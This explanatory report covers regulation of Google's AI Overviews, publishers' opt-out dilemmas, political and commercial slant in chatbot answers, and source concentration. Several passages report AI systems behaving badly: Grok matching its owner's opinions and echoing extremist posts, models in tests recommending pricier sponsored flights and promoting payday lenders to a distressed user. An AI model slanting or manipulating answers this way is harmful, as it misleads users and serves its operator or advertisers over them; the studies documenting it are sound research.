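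That same month, US judge Amit Mehta refused, for lack of evidence, to make Google offer publishers an opt-out. He was deciding on remedies after ruling in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. The experiment, which began four months later, provides some of the missing evidence by showing that Overviews reduce traffic, but it doesn't show whether an opt-out would bring the traffic back.

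### What the UK has ordered

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than the American court. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, a legal label for firms with entrenched power in a digital market. The label lets the CMA set rules that apply only to Google. The CMA first used this power on 3 June 2026. Its *Publisher CR Notice* lists Google's duties towards publishers, a term that covers anyone who puts content on the web.

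Its central distinction is between training and grounding. Grounding means using a page to write or check a particular answer, as an AI system does with the pages it retrieves. The table lists the main duties, with the limits in the notice and in the CMA's guidance on it.

| Subject | What Google must do | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Let a site withhold its content from training and grounding, both in search and in products such as Gemini | Google need not remove content already in its models |
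| Single pages | Let a site withhold individual directories or pages from grounding in search | The control for single pages is not due until 3 March 2027 |
| Workarounds | Not obtain withheld content from other sources | Google may still use open-source datasets |
| Explanation | Explain how it uses content and what the controls cover | Google may leave out information that would seriously harm its business |
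| Figures | Tell publishers how often its AI features show their content and how often people click | The figures combine AI Overviews and AI Mode |
| Credit | Take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a clear way to reach them | Google may also consider design and the user's experience |
| Retaliation | Not push a site down the ordinary results for refusing | Publishers cannot inspect the ranking system, so they depend on the CMA to spot a breach |

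Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026 and run until October 2030. They apply to answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. An American newspaper can therefore withdraw from Overviews shown to British readers, but the rule gives a British newspaper no right to withdraw from those shown to Americans. The ban on retaliation also applies outside the UK, because the CMA worried that Google might punish a site abroad for withdrawing in Britain.

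Two of the limits strongly affect what an AI system learns. First, a refusal does not apply to material already in Google's models, as the CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes* confirm. Second, the exception for open-source datasets probably covers Common Crawl's free archive. The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), which gives the reasons for the decision, records that many publishers objected to this exception. The CMA replied that it was concerned with the content Google collects through its own crawling.

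Publishers also asked the CMA to make Google run separate crawlers for search and AI. Sites could then block the AI crawler themselves, without relying on Google to respect a setting, and see how often it visited. The CMA accepted that separate crawlers could work about as well as better controls, but expected them to cost more, because a small extra load on each website adds up across the web. It also said someone would still have to check what Google did with the pages internally.

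Google also objected, arguing that publishers could free-ride by allowing grounding, which might bring them visitors, while refusing the training that makes the product possible. It added that the rules would burden it more than its AI rivals, which is plainly right, since the duties bind only Google. The rules don't protect a reader who asks ChatGPT about Roundup, or the sites that ChatGPT reads.

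A second set of rules concerns ranking. The CMA's *Fair ranking CR notice*, dated 17 June 2026, takes effect on 17 December. It covers ordinary results, unpaid results inside AI features, and the order of links relative to those features, but not advertisements. When Google ranks pages, it must not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has a commercial deal with it, has used legal rights against it or has opted out of its AI. Google must also judge its own products by the same objective criteria as equivalent products from other companies.

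The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains an exception to this last duty. The CMA lets Google depart from equal treatment for up to six months after a new feature appears in the UK, because Google said it needs time to work out where on the page the feature belongs. The exception does not normally cover improvements to existing features. Google still may not count an opt-out against a publisher during those months.

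The remaining clauses give publishers warning and a way to complain. Google must announce a ranking change at least 30 business days ahead if publishers could prepare for it, and 15 business days ahead if the change is large and Google can explain it but publishers can't prepare for it. If at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days of the change, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Google must also answer requests to reconsider penalties its staff impose manually, and offer a way to settle disputes with sites it has manually removed from its index.

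The ranking rules could matter more for traffic than the opt-out, since almost all of the traffic loss in the experiment occurred when the Overview was above the links. The rules cover the order of links relative to AI features. But they require Google to treat its own products and other companies' equivalents equally, and an ordinary web page may not count as equivalent to an Overview. Unless the CMA reads this requirement broadly, Google can probably keep its summary at the top.

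### What happens when one site opts out

Suppose ten gardening sites have equally good, equally ranked pages on whether Roundup is safe, and together they get every click from 1,000 searches on the question. On the experiment's figures, they would get 620 clicks in total, or 62 each, if the results page had no Overview, and 370, or 37 each, if it had one.

Now suppose one site opts out. Google can still write the Overview from the other nine, so the Overview stays at the top of the page and total clicks stay at 370. The site that left keeps its ordinary link but loses the few visitors who came through the links in the Overview. Agarwal and Sen found that Overview links brought in about 8% of all clicks. In this example, that is about 30 of the 370, leaving about 340 from ordinary links, or 34 for each site.

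| Sites that opt out | Is there an Overview? | Clicks for each site still in | Clicks for each site that left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 37 | – |
| One | Yes | 37 | 34 |
| Five | Yes | 40 | 34 |
| Nine | Yes | 64 | 34 |
| All ten | No | – | 62 |

If only one site leaves, it loses three clicks and nothing changes for the reader. If all ten leave, each gains 25 clicks. But as others leave, the sites that stay get more clicks, because fewer of them share the links in the Overview. The last site would get 64 clicks by staying and 62 by leaving. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, because each site does better by staying, whatever the others do, although all of them would do better if they all left.

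The last comparison is very close. If links in the Overview brought in less than about 7.5% of clicks, the tenth site would gain by leaving too, but only after the other nine had given up their share. The example also assumes that Google will show an Overview as long as one site allows it. Google might drop the summary if having a single source made it too poor, in which case fewer sites would have to leave.

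Other assumptions make joint withdrawal look easier than it is. Real questions have far more than ten possible sources. For a question about Roundup, Google could draw on a health agency, a discussion forum or Bayer itself. Training may also have given Google's model enough information to answer without any of the gardening sites. If only independent publishers withdrew, Google would still produce the Overview, which might rely more on companies with something to sell.

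An opt-out is more useful to a publisher with information nobody else has. If only one newspaper has obtained an internal Monsanto email and it refuses to let Google use its article, Google has no other source for an answer about the email until another site reports the contents. This is the best argument for the page-level control, because a newspaper could keep its exclusive reports out of Overviews and leave in pages Google could easily replace, such as its weather page. The CMA likewise expects page-level control to suit publishers who can realistically withdraw only some of their content.

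The UK rules let publishers opt out of Google's AI features, but this gives most of them little bargaining power. Some publishers told the CMA that they would not dare to opt out, because so many people now rely on AI Overviews. The CMA still thinks the controls will improve publishers' position. It says it will watch whether they secure fair payment and will bring forward further measures if they don't.

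### Europe and elsewhere

The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google uses publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI without appropriate payment or a workable way to refuse. After Google announced an opt-out for AI search in June 2026, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire about it, according to The Express Tribune's *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, reports that the answers were due by 28 August and may determine whether the Commission considers the opt-out enough.

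The investigation was still open in late October. *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026) describes how five French associations added evidence from France, where Google launched Overviews only on 22 July. If the Commission finds against Google, it can impose a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. For its decision to be useful, the Commission would also have to define what counts as a workable refusal. The example of the ten sites suggests that a setting each publisher uses alone would have little effect.

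Euronews' *Google AI summaries* (2026) reports that French daily newspapers also complained to their national competition authority in August, asking it to make Google pay for Overviews. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that this demand echoes a July ruling against Meta. The French approach is more direct than the British one because publishers would not have to leave the Overview before asking for money.

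Brazil's antitrust regulator has also received a complaint about Overviews. Turkey's competition authority issued an interim order on 8 October 2026. Interim orders apply during an investigation, which matters because a full case can take years and readers may have changed their habits before it ends.

The EU has a second tool in the Digital Markets Act, which sets rules in advance for the largest platforms. On 23 July 2026 the Commission found that Google had broken the ban on favouring its own services in search results, and fined it €460 million. A separate fine of €430 million concerned its app store. The search decision does not cover the AI answers that Google places above other sites' links.

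The European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026) names the services that Google favoured, including shopping comparison, flights, hotels, maps, translation, sports results and games. PPC Land, which read the full text, notes that the decision does not mention AI Overviews or AI Mode. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) says only that Google has proposed ways to apply the decision's principles to the two features and that talks will continue.

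The reasoning could extend to AI answers if three conditions hold. Google must offer a service distinct from its search engine, similar services from other companies must also appear in the results, and Google must treat its own more favourably. The Commission can find a service distinct if people can use it for something other than searching the web, such as playing a game, or if Google builds it with data from selected suppliers rather than the web at large. The sports results qualified as distinct on the second ground because they rely mainly on licensed data.

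Overviews don't fit this test easily. Google generates them from its ordinary web index, so it can argue that they are another form of search result. A Frankfurt court has interpreted the idea of a separate product narrowly, though it acknowledged that how the law classifies AI summaries is unsettled. AI Mode, which is conversational, may be easier to treat as a separate service. Treating Google's AI answers as separate would also become easier if the company began to build them mostly from licensed content.

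If the Commission did bring such a case, the law would not require it to prove that the favouritism harmed anyone, so arguments about the quality of clicks would matter much less. But the law protects companies that offer services similar to Google's. Equal prominence might help a rival AI search engine and leave a gardening site below two AI summaries instead of one.

### Bargaining together, or getting paid

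Publishers gain only by leaving together, so the obvious answer is some form of joint action. Google has no reason to pay one of ten interchangeable sites, because the other nine already supply the same content. If all ten act together, they can threaten to take away the Overview, and they should accept no less than the value of the 250 clicks they lose to it in every 1,000 searches.

Competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to withhold their products, so publishers would normally need an exemption or a law that lets them bargain as a group. The argument for allowing this is that Google, unlike an ordinary customer, controls the main route to their readers, and bargaining together would be meant to balance that control.

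A group of publishers with the right to withhold would also have considerable power. It could charge more than its members have lost, or keep small sites out, and it would have some say over what the public's most common source of answers can read. But the group would be hard to keep together. In the example, the one site that refuses to join goes from 37 clicks to 64 without doing anything, and every member would be similarly tempted to make a private deal.

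A law that requires payment would avoid the problem of holdouts. One respondent to the CMA's consultation argued that an opt-out would not work and called for compulsory licensing instead. The EU's copyright directive gave publishers a right to refuse or charge a fee, but the respondent said Google's stronger position had undermined that right in practice. Publishers who can't afford to refuse can't negotiate a high price, so a regulator would probably have to set the price or appoint someone to do so.

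The right price isn't obvious. Overviews brought Google no extra searches or advertisement clicks in the experiment, so Google may gain less from them in the short run than publishers lose. It might drop Overviews on some topics rather than compensate publishers in full. Google presumably expects a longer-term gain that a two-week experiment can't measure, such as keeping people who would otherwise take their questions to ChatGPT.

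How publishers are paid also matters. A fee for each citation is easy to measure, and Agarwal and Sen think it could serve as an intermediate step. But it would not replace what a publisher gains from a visit, when a reader may subscribe, come back or learn to recognise the site's name. They also warn that large publishers would get better licensing terms than small ones, and that licensing could leave publishers heavily dependent on Google's money. A newspaper that relies on these payments may be less willing to investigate the company.

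The two researchers would also consider changes to the page itself, such as more prominent links to sources. Moving Overviews further down might help more, since those lower on the page had no measurable effect on clicks, but researchers need to test this by varying the position at random. A design rule would have an advantage over payment because it would benefit every site on the page, including those too small to negotiate, and would send readers back to the original wording.

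Payment alone would not give a gardening site any say in how Google words its Overview on Roundup.

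## Who decides the political and commercial slant of AI answers?

The company that runs an AI system has the final say over its wording, but it doesn't choose every slant. Some come from training decisions made without politics in mind, and outsiders usually can't tell these slants from deliberate ones.

### How a slant gets into the answers

Companies typically tune a model by paying people to compare its answers, then training it to produce more answers like the ones those people preferred. If those people, or the guidelines they work from, favour one way of describing abortion or glyphosate, the model can pick up the preference without anyone intending it. Tuning can also be used to create a slant deliberately. In 2024 the researcher David Rozado shifted models' political leanings with a modest amount of extra training.

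Some companies publish rules for how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, makes objectivity the default on contested questions. Critics can hold the company to these rules, but they can't see how it applies them in training.

A quicker method is the system prompt, standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation and that users don't normally see. The operator can rewrite them in minutes. The operator can also decide which websites the system may search or should prefer, and let the system adapt its answers to what it knows about each user.

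| Means | How fast the company can change it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings in training | Weeks or months | Only the answers that result |
| Published rules | Any time, but the model may need retraining | The text, but not how the company applies it |
| Standing instructions | Minutes | What the company publishes, or what users coax out of the model |
| Choice of sources | Hours | The cited pages, but often not those the system read or excluded |
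| Personalisation | With every user | Each person's own answers |

Many auditors test models through the programming interface (API) that companies offer to software developers. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, put the same shopping questions to ChatGPT's app and its API, and found that on average the two shared only 12% of their source websites. An audit of the API may therefore miss a slant that users see, or find one that they don't.

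### What happened at xAI

The best-documented cases of an owner's influence come from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Elon Musk founded. Its chatbot, Grok, answers people publicly on Musk's social network X, so its failures are unusually easy to see.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. An xAI co-founder said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt. The company promised to review future changes and began publishing Grok's prompts.

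In early July, xAI added an instruction telling its chatbot, Grok, not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. Within days Grok was praising Hitler on X. The company apologised and said that a code update, active for 16 hours, had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. It traced part of the problem to instructions telling Grok to be blunt and match the tone of the posts it was answering.

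That same week, the programmer Simon Willison asked the new Grok 4 which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and saw in its log that it had searched X for Musk's posts on the subject. Willison found no instruction to do this. xAI explained that, because the model was identified as xAI's, it had searched for the company's or Musk's opinion to match its answer to theirs. The company then instructed Grok to reason independently. If that explanation is right, an owner's views can slant a model's answers even when nobody intends them to.

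Musk also intervened openly. On 10 July Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was polarisation driven by misinformation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix by morning. The next day's answer was low birth rates, one of his long-standing concerns. The New York Times tested successive versions of Grok on 41 political questions and found that by 11 July xAI's changes had moved the answers to the right on more than half of them and to the left on about a third, mostly those on social issues. Musk clearly has the discretion to change answers overnight, but the system prompt is a crude tool and he didn't get everything he seemed to want.

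Grokipedia, the encyclopedia written by Grok that xAI launched in October 2025, may have a longer-lasting effect. Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) found in *What did Elon change?* that its entries on American and British legislators relied on weaker sources than Wikipedia's. The entry on Keir Starmer, then the UK prime minister, included Musk's own criticism of Starmer's record as chief prosecutor.

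*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the Wikipedia and Grokipedia biographies of 1,614 American politicians. Koch and Posztos used a language model to estimate whether the writer of each sentence seemed to support conservatives or liberals. For example, Grokipedia's account of the governor of Ohio signing an abortion law describes him as "a longstanding pro-life advocate", while Wikipedia's just calls him the governor. The Grokipedia biography sounded more conservative than the Wikipedia one for about nine in ten Republicans and about half of Democrats.

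The two researchers conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates each politician's ideology rather than favouring a party. From the most liberal members of Congress to the most conservative, the apparent slant of the text rose twice as steeply on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Grokipedia gave no measurable extra help to Republicans whose races Musk's political group had spent money on, though that test covered only 27 of them.

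But the stretching isn't centred. On the researchers' fitted line, the politicians whose biographies don't shift at all are at about −0.3 on a voting scale where almost all Democrats score below zero. Moderate Democrats therefore tend to shift right along with the Republicans. (Zero on that scale isn't a natural political centre, and the method can't fully separate taking a politician's side from describing their positions.)

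xAI's control over Grokipedia includes the power to neglect it. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages and found no decision on any suggested correction after late April. More than 13,000 suggestions were waiting, and the public log had relabelled some accepted edits as rejected. People who avoid Musk's products may still get their facts from the site, since a March count found about 356,000 citations of it in AI answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million.

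### Which way do the leading models lean?

In October 2026, a research studio called Convovo asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US midterm races and told them to name one candidate without hedging. Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok chose the Republican even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts.

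These figures show a consistent direction but give little indication of its strength, because a model that rated one party's candidates only slightly better each time would still name that party in nearly every race. OpenAI objected that the test used the API and demanded a choice, which ChatGPT itself refuses to make. Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that the study's leader, Tapan Parikh, later used simple tricks to get the consumer apps to choose, and the results were largely similar. Parikh is more concerned about indirect questions, such as which issues matter most in an election, because the same leaning could affect those answers with no refusal to alert the user.

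Grok's choice of sources probably matters a good deal. Its searches returned a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose a candidate in 27 of 30 cases without web access, though it may simply have known too little about the candidates. The researchers also noticed extra, invisible instructions in some Grok queries, so the prompts xAI publishes may not show outsiders everything Grok is told.

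In 2025 the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had about 10,000 Americans judge the slant of 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. They saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models and the weakest in Google's. Asking the models to be neutral reduced the slant that people saw.

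In November 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models help both sides of an issue equally well, using 1,350 pairs of opposing requests, such as for essays for and against a policy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%. Anthropic used its own model as the grader, so its high score for Claude deserves some caution.

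All the models in the 2025 tests are now old, and the three methods define neutrality differently. It could mean having no preference, seeming fair to readers across the spectrum, or giving both sides equal help. A model can do well by one definition and badly by another. Grok 4 treated paired requests almost equally, while its successor nearly always picks the Republican.

None of these tests settles what a model should do when the evidence favours one side. If most studies of a policy find that it fails, an accurate summary will look slanted to the policy's supporters, but a summary that gives both sides equal space will mislead readers. Jillian Fisher and colleagues argued in 2025 that complete political neutrality is impossible for AI, and that developers should pick a workable approximation and be open about it. I think this is roughly right, but it lets the company choose the approximation.

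### What governments ask for

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. These models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and their developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A company can apparently keep a slant that it discloses.

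The principles are worded neutrally, but the order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a source of distortion, as MeriTalk notes. The guidance that followed in December is less charged. It uses the word "woke" only in the order's title, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires agencies to put the principles into new contracts and to obtain basic documents from vendors, along with a way for users to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and details of any changes a vendor made to satisfy a foreign government. A vendor that refuses to correct a violation can lose the contract. But the guidance sets no score that a model must reach, so an official who dislikes an answer has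 wide discretion to call it biased.

Ten months after the guidance, OpenAI's model still named Democrats in 97% of Convovo's races, so the order doesn't seem to have pushed that model to the right. This is weak evidence, because a vendor can give agencies a separately instructed version without changing the public one. The larger risk is that companies adjust the model everyone uses to stay on good terms with a major customer, and outsiders would struggle to detect such a change.

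China regulates the answers that AI services give the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites subversion or undermines national unity. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. An accompanying technical standard sets out tests for compliance. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer.

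Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu reported in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in 2026 that DeepSeek's model refused 36% of 145 questions about Chinese politics, compared with under 3% for OpenAI's GPT and Meta's Llama. Users can tell from a refusal that something is missing, but not from a fluent answer that leaves out the same facts. Some of the slant may come from training on text published by a controlled press.

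### Who pays for the answer

Advertising gives AI companies another reason to slant answers. In February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT among American adults on its free and cheapest paid plans. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now shows ads to free and Go users* reports that OpenAI chooses ads based partly on the topic of the conversation and earlier chats, and keeps them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. By October, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users and a new visual ad format, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026).

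Google sells ads in AI Overviews and AI Mode. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) describes their expansion to ten more countries in October and, in the US, to follow-up questions. In January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, but *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind job listing that points to ads based on people's conversations.

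OpenAI promises that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and the best outside evidence is consistent with this. Lurie, Encarnación and colleagues ran 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads, all clearly separate from the answers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts from poorer neighbourhoods saw more ads, but the researchers couldn't establish why. The audit shows where the ads appeared but couldn't rule out a subtle effect on the wording of the answers above them.

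Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI uses a separate language model to interpret the conversation and run the ad auction. That could keep advertisers away from the model that writes the answer. Other designs separate ads from answers less clearly. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Testing Text Link Ads In Google AI Mode* that Google was testing ads that look like ordinary AI Mode text under a "Sponsored" label. Willison (2026) points to an OpenAI mock-up in which a user clicks on an ad for a holiday cottage and starts chatting with the advertiser's bot.

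Laboratory tests show that it would take little to remove the separation. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel assistant choosing between two flights. The system prompt encouraged the models to favour sponsoring airlines but did not firmly order them to. The sponsored flight cost nearly twice as much, yet 18 of the models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, the models recommended it more often to users who seemed well off (64%) than to those who seemed poor (49%).

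Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the test on 12 models, most of them newer, and got broadly similar results. They also found an easy defence. Asking first for a neutral comparison table cut the ten open models' rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. But users have to suspect a slant before they would think to do this. In another test, two older OpenAI models instructed to promote payday lenders did so to a user in financial distress in all 200 trials.

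These experiments show that a company could start slanting its live answers for money by adding a sentence or two to a prompt that nobody outside the company can read, though they don't show that any company does this. ChatGPT would also be effective at selling products. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that when it recommended products, it expressed a personal preference in 79% of answers, compared with 7% for Gemini.

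### Can users protect themselves by leaving?

The usual reply is that competition discourages companies from slanting their chatbots' answers. Users noticed each of Grok's worst episodes within days, xAI reversed most of the changes, and anyone who objected could switch to a rival chatbot. Rivals do differ, both in the sources they use and in their political answers. When ChatGPT and Gemini were given the same shopping question, they had no source website in common in about three-quarters of comparisons, and Grok and GPT give nearly opposite answers about political candidates.

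But people noticed those episodes because they were absurd. Nobody can count the changes that went unnoticed, and an answer that gives one side's argument slightly more space gives people little reason to share a screenshot. The covert chatbot in the basic income experiment, for instance, aroused some suspicion, but people didn't use it less. The threat of losing users limits how far a company can slant its answers, but it probably does little to prevent a mild slant.

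Advertising is a more direct test of whether people will leave, because they can see the ads. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* puts the share expected to move to a paid plan at only about 6%. Free users can also turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. Leaving is harder in search, where people get an AI Overview without choosing it. Grokipedia is harder still to leave, because its text can reach people through a rival's answer.

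Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, let users escape a company's slant more completely. The user controls the system prompt, no company can suddenly change the model, and a skilled team can retrain it. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions the original avoided. But few people will go to that trouble, and most who use an open model get it through a service whose operator writes the prompt and chooses the sources. Many of the strongest open models also come from Chinese companies, so someone who switches to avoid an American company's slant may get one that Beijing required.

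## Does influence concentrate in the sources that AI reads most?

AI intermediaries take most of their facts from pages that their operators did not write. If a few websites supply most of that material, the people who run those sites could affect answers on many subjects at once. Source concentration is how much of the material that AI answers cite or draw on comes from a few websites.

### Measuring concentration

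Economists use the Herfindahl index to measure how far a few firms dominate a market, and it works for sources too. Take each site's share of the citations, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If four sites receive 40, 30, 20 and 10% of citations, the index is the sum of their squared shares, 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. It would be 0.10 for ten sites with equal shares and 1 for a single site with every citation. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of sites with equal shares that would be just as concentrated, which is about 3.3 for the four sites.

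Studies of AI search often use the Gini index instead. It runs from 0, when every site that appears gets the same number of citations, to nearly 1, when one site gets almost all of them. It can be a misleading measure of power, because a system that cited only two sites, equally often, would have a Gini index of 0 even though two publishers supplied everything. Its Herfindahl index would be 0.5.

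### What the studies found

In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) put 55,936 queries to six AI search systems and to Google and Bing. All six AI systems had a lower Gini index, a measure of concentration, than the two search engines, but the difference was statistically clear only for Gemini and Grok, and for ChatGPT against Google but not Bing. Of the websites that turned up, 38% appeared in both kinds of search, 37% only in AI search, and the rest only in Google or Bing.

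AI search spreads its citations slightly more evenly overall, but each reader sees fewer sources. An AI answer cited 3.4 websites on average, compared with 7.3 on the first page of search results. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers.

News looks more concentrated. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed 366,087 citations from real users' conversations with 12 models in spring 2025. Only 9% of the citations went to news outlets. OpenAI's models gave 67.3% of their news citations to the 20 outlets they cited most, compared with 31.9% for Google's models and 28.5% for Perplexity's. Reuters alone received 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and the Associated Press received 12.2%.

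Squaring and adding the shares that Yang lists gives OpenAI a Herfindahl index of about 0.08, equivalent to 12 outlets with equal shares. Google and Perplexity score around 0.01 or less, equivalent to at least 80. Yang's Gini figures rank Perplexity as clearly more unequal than Google because Perplexity cited hundreds of outlets only once or twice, which raises the Gini index without giving any outlet more power.

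*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI answers to 11,000 real Google queries cited individual sites. An older OpenAI model with web search cited Wikipedia for 49% of the queries, and Google's AI Overviews cited it for 28%. Google showed an Overview for only 58% of the queries, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI's model also cited Britannica for 9% of queries, Reuters for 5% and AP for 4%, and almost never cited social media. Overviews cited Reddit for 7%.

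Google's ordinary results included Wikipedia for 81% of the queries and Reddit for 42%. Dependence on these two sites therefore began well before AI, although readers could choose among the links. The choice of queries also makes Wikipedia's role look larger than it is, because they come from a Google dataset that kept only questions for which Wikipedia ranked near the top.

A citation doesn't show how much a page contributed to an answer. Huang and colleagues split answers into individual claims and used a language model to estimate how well each cited page supported them. In AI Overviews, Wikipedia contributed about 5 percentage points more than the pages cited beside it, while Reddit and similar forums contributed 22 points less. The method favours long pages, so it probably overstates Wikipedia's advantage, but the forum result suggests that Google sometimes cites a forum without taking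 much from it.

The three studies seem to disagree mainly because they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted every kind of website, and an AI system needs different sites to answer questions about recipes, football and tax. Yang counted only news, where one agency can cover almost any event. Yang also had no ordinary search results for comparison, so the high figure for OpenAI doesn't show that AI concentrates news more than Google's list of links did. All three studies miss pages that a system reads but doesn't cite.

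The figures also go out of date quickly. According to Similarweb data cited by the public-relations firm 5W, Wikipedia received 13.2% of ChatGPT's US citations in early 2026 and Reddit received 12.0%. But Muck Rack, which sells public-relations software, reports very different results in its *2026 AI“阅读习惯”洞察报告*, a study of more than 25 million links. In that study, ChatGPT cited Reddit 16 times and Claude never did, while Reddit was the site Gemini cited most. The two studies may have used very different questions, or ChatGPT may have changed in between. The British think tank IPPR (2026) warns that AI companies' choice of sources can change overnight.

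Concentration may matter more in languages with fewer well-indexed sites. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked six chatbots 2,100 questions about same-day BBC stories in six languages. The chatbots did worst in Hindi, answering 79% of questions correctly, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. When they answered in Hindi, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi news outlet. The volunteers who write English Wikipedia therefore have some influence over what Hindi speakers learn about events in India.

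### Who gets paid

AI companies now pay some of the sources they read. The *AI Licensing Deals Study* (OtterlyAI and PressRanger, 2026) counts 91 confirmed deals with news publishers between 2023 and July 2026. Most terms are secret. The table combines the study's figures with those in *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) and adds a deal from *Pay Us for Our Content* (White, 2026), a media newsletter.

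| Publisher | AI company | Reported value |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp | OpenAI | About $250 million over five years |
| News Corp | Meta | Up to $50 million a year |
| The New York Times | Amazon | $20–25 million a year |
| People Inc. | OpenAI | At least $16 million a year |
| Mediahuis | Google | €40 million |

Rob Kelly, who has logged 99 AI licensing deals, explains in The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) that rights to train models are disappearing from these deals. AI companies increasingly want current material for retrieval. OpenAI's agreement with the Guardian lets ChatGPT show short summaries and extracts with credit, according to Press Gazette. In September 2026, the Indian Express Group signed a similar deal covering seven languages, the marketing firm Foundation reports.

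More AI companies moved to license publishers' content in November 2026. *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time* (Ehsan, 2026) reports a deal with AP, after years of Anthropic relying on the argument that copyright law let it train without paying. *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) describes a multi-year agreement. Apple offered terms to more than 20 news organisations, some of them local, for its assistant Siri, according to Editor and Publisher's *Apple strikes AI deals with national, international and local news publishers*.

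Reddit sells Google and OpenAI access to its users' posts through a data feed. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google pays about $60 million a year. The people who write the posts get none of it. Wikipedia's licence already lets anyone copy its text, even for profit, so its parent organisation, the Wikimedia Foundation, can't charge for permission. Instead, it runs a paid service called Wikimedia Enterprise, which sells companies such as Google a faster and more convenient feed of the same articles.

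Most publishers get nothing from the market. According to Price, those largely missing from it include local newspapers, regional broadcasters, indigenous media and publishers in languages other than English. The Reuters Institute reported that OpenAI seemed to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. *AI News Audit* (Bridgman and Owen, 2026) reports that OpenAI had signed none in Canada by March 2026 and that the major publishers there were suing it. OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that even among publishers with deals, five media groups received 69% of the citations.

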